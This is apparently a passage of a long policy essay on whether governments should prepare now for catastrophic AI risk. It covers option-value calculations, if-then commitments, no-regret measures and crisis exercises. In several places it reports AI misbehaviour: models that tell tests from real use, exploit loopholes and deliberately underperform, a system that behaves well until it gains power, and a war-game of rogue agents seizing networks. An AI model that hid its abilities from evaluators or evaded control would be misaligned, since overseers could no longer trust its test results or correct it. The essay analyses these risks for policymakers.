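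A narrower rule would reduce the conflict. A government could restrict only the most capable models and require their makers to give outside researchers access. Most models would stay open, and auditors could still examine the restricted ones. But the auditors would depend on the government to enforce that access, and the largest companies would keep exclusive control of the best systems. Whether the restriction is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the restriction would reduce the risk. Grunewald made a similar argument about the whole dispute, saying that if people agreed about the size of the danger, they would have little left to say about distraction.

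## Why not wait for clearer evidence?

In a few years, people may know much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is and which restrictions would help prevent it. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still want governments to study it now and act later.

One reason to wait is that early rules can target the wrong thing. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies have since learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when answering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, warns that this may make the thresholds less effective. A model could stay below the threshold in training and still be more dangerous than one above it.

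A bad rule can also be hard to remove. The officials who enforce it depend on it for their jobs, and companies that have already paid to comply may like that it burdens newcomers. Sencer thought the swine flu programme became harder to stop once the president had announced it.

These are good reasons to wait if someone is collecting evidence in the meantime and that evidence will arrive in time to be used.

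### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge thought that the evidence usually arrives too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). He argued that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

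Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations knew about these problems but had built their lives around cars. He blamed the way technologies come to depend on each other, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that people and companies gain an interest in keeping a technology as it is.

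Something similar is happening with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that a small number of models support services in health care, finance and education. If a government found a serious fault in one of those models, withdrawing it would disrupt all the services that rely on it.

The dilemma doesn't favour either side, because early action is ill-informed and late action is difficult. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objected that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of what might go wrong. For example, if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody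 could have known to monitor it.

Croy concluded that people need at least rough predictions and often have them. The effects of electric cars were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of petrol cars were in 1908. AI in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two. Researchers have a long list of things to monitor, such as whether a model can break into computer systems, but they can't be sure the list includes whatever would cause a catastrophe.

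### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), calls this problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. This evidence can change quickly. After the experts had finished writing the edition, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than earlier models on tests of reasoning and programming, and Bengio, who chairs the review, had to add a note saying so.

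The 2026 edition explains in more detail why evidence arrives slowly. Scientists can't yet reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release often fail to predict how it will behave afterwards. Companies also keep some information private, including safety problems found during development, and have more capable models than the public can use. Major laws take years to pass, while the best models improve from month to month.

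Some of the evidence may become less reliable over time. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If that continues, a government that waits five years could have many more test results but less reason to trust them. This seriously weakens the case for waiting, which assumes that the evidence will become clearer.

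In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind warn that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but they also reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. They propose working on some risks now and deferring others until there is evidence about the abilities that would make them possible. They expect this to be safe as long as safety research speeds up along with AI, so that people foresee each risk before it happens. A sudden leap of the kind the 2025 edition describes could prove this forecast about the pace of research wrong.

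### Will a clear signal come in time?

Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* describes two mistakes people make when experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. The first is to choose the most convenient forecast. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also think it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. But a 20% chance of losing the town is reason enough to plan an evacuation, even though an eruption is unlikely.

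The second mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when only hasty and clumsy responses will be left. Useful preparation often takes years. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to have any influence. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, hardly anyone worked on AI governance, the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. If others hadn't started early, a government that waited for a clear warning before hiring such people would have had nobody to hire.

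Ord acknowledges that acting early has risks too. Campaigners who name a year for the arrival of dangerous AI may lose credibility if it doesn't arrive by then. He also suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be planning too much around an early arrival, and neglecting slower projects that would help if dangerous AI came later.

Uncertainty can last until the event even if everyone reasons perfectly. A reader of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before the first roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the roll that produces the 1. AI gives more clues than a die because people can watch it improve, but nobody knows which improvement will be the last one needed.

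*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, contains the best-known argument against waiting for a signal. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky explains that people don't want to look panicky, so each person stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving the building socially acceptable.

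"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that no event will clearly signal that AGI is near, because people will always be able to dispute what any new achievement means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later.

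Yudkowsky also described a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. He took this as a sign that their long forecasts weren't based on any real model of progress. One panel is weak evidence about a field, but forecasters have since predicted AI's abilities poorly, which supports his suspicion.

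Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts, replied that even real fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. She thinks concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admitted that it might still be too slow for AI.

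Grace's account fits the years since 2017 better, because worry about AI has become respectable without any single alarm. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the extinction statement in 2023. By September 2026, such worry was familiar enough to be tedious: *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post".

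But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disputing what the evidence means, and although worrying about AI has become respectable, people still don't agree about what to do. Forlini mainly complained that the latest warning didn't say how anyone should respond. After a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, the Effective Altruism Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* said that society was mostly not waking up to the risk, but expressed hope that the incident might change that.

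People who want to wait often think of themselves as conservative, but that word can have opposite meanings, as it did for Szilard and Fermi. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes a 2001 example from Yudkowsky. A conservative estimate of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a conservative design for the same bridge assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks.

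### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy" against it. Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing California's bill on catastrophic risks, saying that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting too high a standard of evidence for AI policy can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers learned little. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be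 used against them in court.

Casper and colleagues therefore divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what companies can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how companies go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Ignorance can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place, while Britain and the United States had one each. (Several US states have since passed laws of this kind.)

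Casper and colleagues answer two objections. Some may complain that the measures would burden companies, but they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. Others may fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuades lawmakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

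The second answer is convincing, but the first is less so, because a small company may not have promised anything or be able to afford an independent risk assessment. Casper and colleagues also say that process rules often have little downside, but they overlook Croy's point that people have to know roughly what to look for. Officials could collect thousands of pages about the wrong dangers and feel reassured by them.

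The paper also compares calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and notes that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is strained, because nobody has evidence about an AI catastrophe comparable to the evidence on smoking in 1965. When one of the quoted doctors urged Congress that year not to act without better evidence, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer.

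The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The seventeen also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in either. In 2025, all seventeen and three others published another article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, in the journal *Science*. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules, and both sides accept that weak evidence can justify delaying those.

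### What an option is worth

Some proposals for AI policy, such as "Radical Optionality", are based on option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a government can do nothing, adopt strict rules, or build capacity, which might mean hiring people who can test AI models and drafting emergency powers in advance.

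| Choice | Cost now | Further cost if the danger comes | Expected cost at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Build capacity | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Adopt strict rules | 10 | 20 | 11 |

Each expected cost is the cost now plus 5% of the further cost. For capacity, this is 1 + (0.05 × 40) = 3. Capacity lowers the loss by 60 because the government can respond quickly once it sees the danger. At a 5% chance, the ability to respond quickly is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3, and the government pays only 1 for it.

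If the chance of danger is p, capacity has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 1 + 40p is less than 100p, which is when p is above about 1.7%. It has a lower expected loss than strict rules when 1 + 40p is less than 10 + 20p, which is when p is below 45%. Two officials who put the chance of danger at 2% and 40% should therefore make the same choice, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

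Different numbers can favour waiting or strictness. The next table keeps the chance at 5% and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Do nothing | Build capacity | Strict rules | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity costs 4 now, not 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | Do nothing |
| Capacity works badly and leaves a loss of 85, not 40 | 5 | 5.25 | 11 | Do nothing |
| Strict rules cost 1.5 now, not 10 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Strict rules |
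| All three losses are ten times larger | 50 | 21 | 20 | Strict rules |

The last row shows why people who expect extinction tend to favour strict rules even at fairly low probabilities. But it assumes the rules work. If strict rules drove AI development to less careful companies or countries and raised the original loss from 100 to 120, they would be the worst choice at every probability.

Waiting also looks better if a warning is likely. Suppose a government that does nothing at first sometimes sees the danger coming and builds capacity just in time, which reduces its loss from 100 to 41. At a 5% chance of danger, waiting then has a lower expected loss than building capacity now only if the warning comes in time in more than about 68% of the cases where the danger is real. Ord and Yudkowsky would put the chance of a timely warning far lower.

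The result also changes if rules are easy to repeal. In the example, strict rules cost 10 even if the danger is imaginary. If the government could discover early that the danger was imaginary and repeal the rules when they had cost only 1, the expected cost of strict rules would fall from 11 to 2.45, less than the cost of capacity. The difficulty of repealing rules is therefore one of the best arguments for waiting, and a reason to give strict rules an expiry date.

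### Commitments with a trigger

A company or government can also decide now what it will do if a particular sign of danger appears, which people who work on AI policy call an if-then commitment. For example, a company might commit to tightening its security and monitoring how people use a model if tests show that the model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the actions in such frameworks depend on triggers like this. OpenAI said in its framework that it would halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until its safeguards met a set standard.

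Such commitments require people to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, which the swine flu committee failed to do in 1976. In his essay, Yudkowsky says anyone who wants to wait should have a schedule of what to start and when, and these commitments provide one. A trigger need not require proof. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

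Waiting for clearer evidence works only if someone measures the danger and then acts on the result. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and experimenters have already seen models deliberately underperform. Testers may also miss something, so finding no danger doesn't show that there is none. A model could also gain a dangerous ability between one test and the next.

A good test doesn't help if the company ignores the result. Companies mostly write their own thresholds and judge their own results, and delaying a release can lose them customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks have no standard outside audits, and that a study of earlier voluntary promises found companies had kept some better than others. A government could hire its own testers and give them the power to block a release, but it would have to do so before the first trigger,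 while the evidence was still unclear.

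## What preparation is worth having even if the danger never comes?

A government that hires people to test AI models has to pay them even if no model turns out to be dangerous. The expense is easier to justify if the testers are useful anyway. A no-regret measure is worth its cost whether or not the feared event happens, so being cheap isn't enough to qualify. A cheap smoke alarm gives only reassurance to a household that never has a fire. A fireproof roof is useful even without a fire because it keeps out the rain, though it costs far more.

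The threshold formula can show the difference. Suppose a measure costs C and brings benefits worth B even if the danger is imaginary. The danger then has to justify only the rest of the cost, so the threshold probability becomes

p* = (C − B) ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a hypothetical $100 million testing programme would remove 0.01% of the risk of catastrophe. If it does nothing else, and we again count only American lives, it is worth funding when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 3,300. If the testers also prevent $60 million of ordinary computer crime, the threshold falls to about 1 in 8,000. If they prevent $100 million, the threshold is zero, so even someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should support the programme.

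Few real proposals come with a figure for C, and hardly any with one for B, but a rough sorting is possible.

| Measure | Cost | Use if AI never becomes very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Disease early-warning systems | Public money | High, because natural epidemics will still happen |
| Backup systems for water, power and hospitals | Public and private money | High, because of storms, faults and ordinary hackers |
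| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Some frivolous lawsuits | Moderate |
| Regular reports to government on the most capable models | A few emails a year from about five companies | Low |
| Equipment to verify a treaty on AI | Several billion dollars | Very low |
| A ten-year delay to superintelligence | Ten years of whatever it would have provided | None |

### Measures that cost little

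Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should avoid strict rules for now but build up the knowledge, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. They think transformative AI could arrive within ten years, and that its military uses would be so important that governments would have to regulate it somehow. They expect a government that started preparing only when the need was obvious to regulate clumsily, hurting AI companies as well as the public.

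They want companies to report safety test results to the government, and employees to be free to report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would hire specialists, test models themselves and set standards for protecting models from theft. The stated burden on companies is small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and later officials abandoned, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. None of them objected to the basic idea.

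Winter and Bullock also want definitions that officials can update quickly. California's 2024 bill, which was vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have revised its own rule much sooner.

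CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends similar measures to the US government. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) sorts them into three capacities:

- Situational awareness means noticing new risks early. CNAS wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.
- Agile policymaking means changing the rules quickly when a risk appears. This would require contingency plans for particular emergencies and a working group drawn from several agencies.
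- Incident response means containing the damage. Officials and companies would rehearse together and review what went wrong after each real incident.

CNAS argues that a bad AI accident could cause a backlash like the one after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear power back by decades. Someone who mainly wants AI to advance quickly could therefore want the government to handle smaller accidents well, even if they find the idea of extinction absurd.

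Winter and Bullock go much further, saying governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on keeping their options open because even a 5% chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That doesn't follow, since the good effect could be tiny. At the values used above, a 5% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion is worth $165,000. They also concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, so most of the package would be of little use if the danger never came.

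### What the sceptics recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of AI risk estimates, describe catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system causes disaster by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is.

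Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A smarter system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect such deception. The robot argument is persuasive, but their reply about deception is weaker, because models have become better at telling tests from real use.

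Despite their doubts, they recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They describe three kinds of no-regret policy. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. Another builds knowledge, for instance by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

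Some people who are very worried about AI want several of the same measures. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control of AI if companies keep racing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, lists whistleblower protection and government expertise among the steps he wants soon.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Winter and Bullock | CNAS | Kokotajlo |
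|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get more information from developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by compulsion if voluntary sharing fails | Yes, including their research methods |
| Deliberately delay superintelligence | No | No | Not proposed | Yes |

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds independent audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers to the areas of agreement. It also suggests that governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and pay experts to find security faults in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids. Both measures would make attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

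The essay explains why governments have done so little of this. Resilience needs lawmakers, agencies, hospitals and many businesses to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Voters may also find it more satisfying to see the companies bear the burden.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a fourth kind of policy, which would help if the paper's view of AI is right but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The main example is releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Open release fits that advice poorly, because nobody can recall the copies of a released model.

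### Planning for several futures at once

Officials can look for useful measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five possible futures to test their plans against, and deliberately doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important unknowns and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and added a sixth unknown by separating job losses from the use of AI, because people could use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The other five unknowns are how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, whether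 it stays secure and under control, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

| Future | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, few people adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but many people lose their jobs and security measures fail to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues, workers adapt and the economy booms |
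| Transformation Economy | Progress continues, machines replace many workers and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, and systems with unintended goals pose severe risks |

None of the futures includes any new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each and ask what would change. Suppose a ministry cuts training for engineers because it expects machines to do their work. That might save money in Take-Off, but in Slow Burn the country could run short of engineers. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Carter Price (2026) warns that training for essential jobs could collapse if governments and employers assume that permanent automation is about to arrive.

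The scenarios can show that a plan fails in one future, but not whether fixing it is worth the money. If a $1 billion safeguard helps only in Take-Off, somebody still has to judge whether Take-Off is likely enough to justify the cost. The method is best at finding measures that help in all five futures, because the case for them depends least on that judgement.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has instead asked people to act out AI emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. Each exercise lasted two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack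 to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players had to advise the president, and their advice depended almost entirely on who the attacker was. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down computer networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They thought the government needed better ways to analyse an AI system quickly and trace its origin.

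The players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a selective shutdown was possible. They lacked other things too, including secure communications, backups for essential services and a private channel to China for AI emergencies. Many players doubted that any response would work once a rogue AI had spread so far, so they put most of their hope in preparation.

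The players called some actions "no-regret" because the actions made sense whoever had launched the attack. These included strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating suspect data centres. But isolating a data centre in an emergency can be expensive, and it would be a mistake if there were no attack.

RAND ran this scenario four times. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The scenario assumes a rogue AI, so the exercises aren't evidence that one is likely. They are better evidence of gaps in the government's plans, because experienced officials kept asking for things that didn't exist.

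Some of those gaps would matter in other emergencies too. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which a virus designed with AI escaped and caused a pandemic. The 119 participants ranked disease surveillance and early warning as their top needs. A system that detects an AI-designed virus could also detect a natural one, so surveillance comes close to being a no-regret measure.

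Economic preparation is harder to classify. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption and concludes that AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. Players in nearly every game feared that whole categories of workers would lose their jobs faster than existing support could cope with. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures and recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income is below a set level. "Least regret" is more accurate than "no regret", because a tax and welfare reform on that scale would be expensive even if AI displaced hardly anyone.

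Europe has yet to write a comparable plan. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) want the president of the European Commission to ask someone with both technical credibility and high political standing to write an "AGI Preparedness Report". It would examine how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence, prepare its institutions for rapid change and help to keep the world stable. They suggest finishing it within six months, because they think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. A report costs very little for a government, but it protects nobody if the government neglects its findings, as Britain did after its 2016 flu rehearsal.

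### A ten-year delay

*AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a far more ambitious "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and the agreement delays it until 2040. Companies have to publish their AI research, which lets dozens of other companies catch up and lets each country check what the rest are doing. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing it, so that neither gains from having waited.

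The checking would be fairly cheap. According to the interview summary, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The main drawback is the delay. If superintelligence would have been safe in 2030, people would wait ten years for any medical treatments it could have discovered, and some would die waiting.

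*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives a rough idea of what such limits might cost. It compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that also lets AI agents work on their own. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and is about 3.6 times larger by 2045. Giving up the agents would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output.

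For the United States, that is roughly $34 trillion to $79 trillion. Counting only American lives, a limit that halved the risk of catastrophe would be worthwhile if that risk started above a threshold of about 2% to 5%. A superforecaster who still puts the risk at 0.38% should therefore reject such a limit, while someone who puts it at 10% should accept it.

Plan A is less strict than Sytsma's limit, so these figures may overstate its cost. It would allow AI as good as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and in its scenario the economy grows by about 85% in a single year. But the figures may also understate the cost, because Sytsma's model leaves out what a superintelligence could add to the economy.

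Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Winter and Bullock think sweeping bans on advanced AI are both bad policy and politically unrealistic, partly because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. Plan A includes China from the start, which is meant to address this objection but makes the plan depend on an agreement that does not yet exist.

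A government could still fund part of the plan without committing to the rest. Engineers could develop the verification equipment now, and leaders could decide later whether to use it. The equipment would be wasted if the danger never came, but without it a future president who wanted a treaty might have no way to check that China was complying.

### Who pays, and who might misuse it

Even the cheap measures take up specialists' time, which a budget may not show. Winter and Bullock say that taxpayers would bear most of the expense, but specialists are scarcer than money. AI companies can pay them many times a government salary, and someone who spends five years testing models for the government can't spend those years securing hospital computers. Bullock (2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, so the United States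 could at least afford to do more.

Reporting rules should burden small developers very little as long as they cover only the most advanced models. But a definition simple enough to reassure small companies soon goes out of date. California's lawmakers probably added the $100 million limit to their bill to reassure start-ups, and DeepSeek made that limit obsolete. An agency could update the limit quickly, but it could also lower it until the rule covered small companies. Parliament or Congress could reduce that risk by fixing a minimum company size in law and letting the agency adjust only the technical tests.

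A reporting rule can also fail by collecting too little. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that serious incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. The rule would then be inexpensive for companies but do little good.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents. In their view, US officials in the government's dispute with Anthropic appear to have abused powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies.

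I think they are right to be cautious about emergency powers, but their answer on supervision is incomplete. The White House is no safeguard when the president misuses the power. One reader of Bullock's article said that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence and would make it harder to build up expert staff there. Courts and public disclosure would have to provide some of the protection that Winter and Bullock expect from elected officials.

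The cheap measures may also help least in the worst case. A whistleblower's report helps only if someone has time to act on it, and Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is close. If an AI system took over computer networks within days, a well-staffed testing office might identify the problem and still be unable to stop it. Manual controls for a water system would still be of some use if engineers had installed them beforehand, and they would also keep the water running during an ordinary cyberattack.

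## What have governments and AI companies done with the warning?

By 2016 officials in Washington had heard most of the arguments for and against preparing. The Obama White House asked the public for views on AI that year, and MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, included some of the replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Nick Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, including how to stop an AI system from resisting people who try to interrupt it. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that officials shouldn't use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. The main American society of AI researchers wrote that most people in the field doubted the prospect of superintelligent AI, but it wanted the government to fund research on making AI safer.

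### "Little impact on current policy"

The government responded that October with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A committee of officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They agreed with most private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. They also thought the government should, for the time being, adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. They wanted it to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and fund some research on longer-term problems.

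This is a very optimistic version of the no-regret argument, because some measures, such as equipment to verify a treaty, are useful only if the danger is real. Officials could leave those measures to their successors only if AGI was decades away.

They had some reason to think so. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat humans at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But they noted that progress since about 2010 had surprised experts. On one image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. They also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 24 years away, at 50% or more.

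President Obama told Wired that he had asked his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, perhaps over three to five decades, and he expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming. Researchers had suggested some benchmarks at the White House's workshops, including a single method that could do a range of jobs that had each needed its own method. Language models arguably met that benchmark by 2023.

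### An unlikely risk worth testing for

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year heads of government were talking about extinction. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that they didn't specify who would do the auditing. On 30 October Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It opens with AI's "promise and peril" and lists fraud, discrimination and lost jobs alongside risks to national security. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), the order required developers to give the government their safety test results before releasing a model.

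Four days earlier, Britain's prime minister had made an unusually clear case for preparation. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described losing control of AI as one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act anyway, which is essentially Huw Price's principle. He also said it would be easy to "bury our heads in the sand".

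Sunak nevertheless refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, saying companies should not be "marking their own homework". The weakness of building capacity before making strict rules was that the institute could test a model only if the company agreed.

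The following week, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which they all signed, recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to build shared evidence and develop their own policies, but accepted no binding limits. Sunak's proposal for an international panel of experts led to the scientific review that Bengio chairs.

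Some people thought the summit neglected domestic problems. Gill and Shepley (2023) wanted ministers to give much more attention to preparing the country for AI. They argued this in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

### Newsom's veto and his second law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. Among other things, it would have required companies to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

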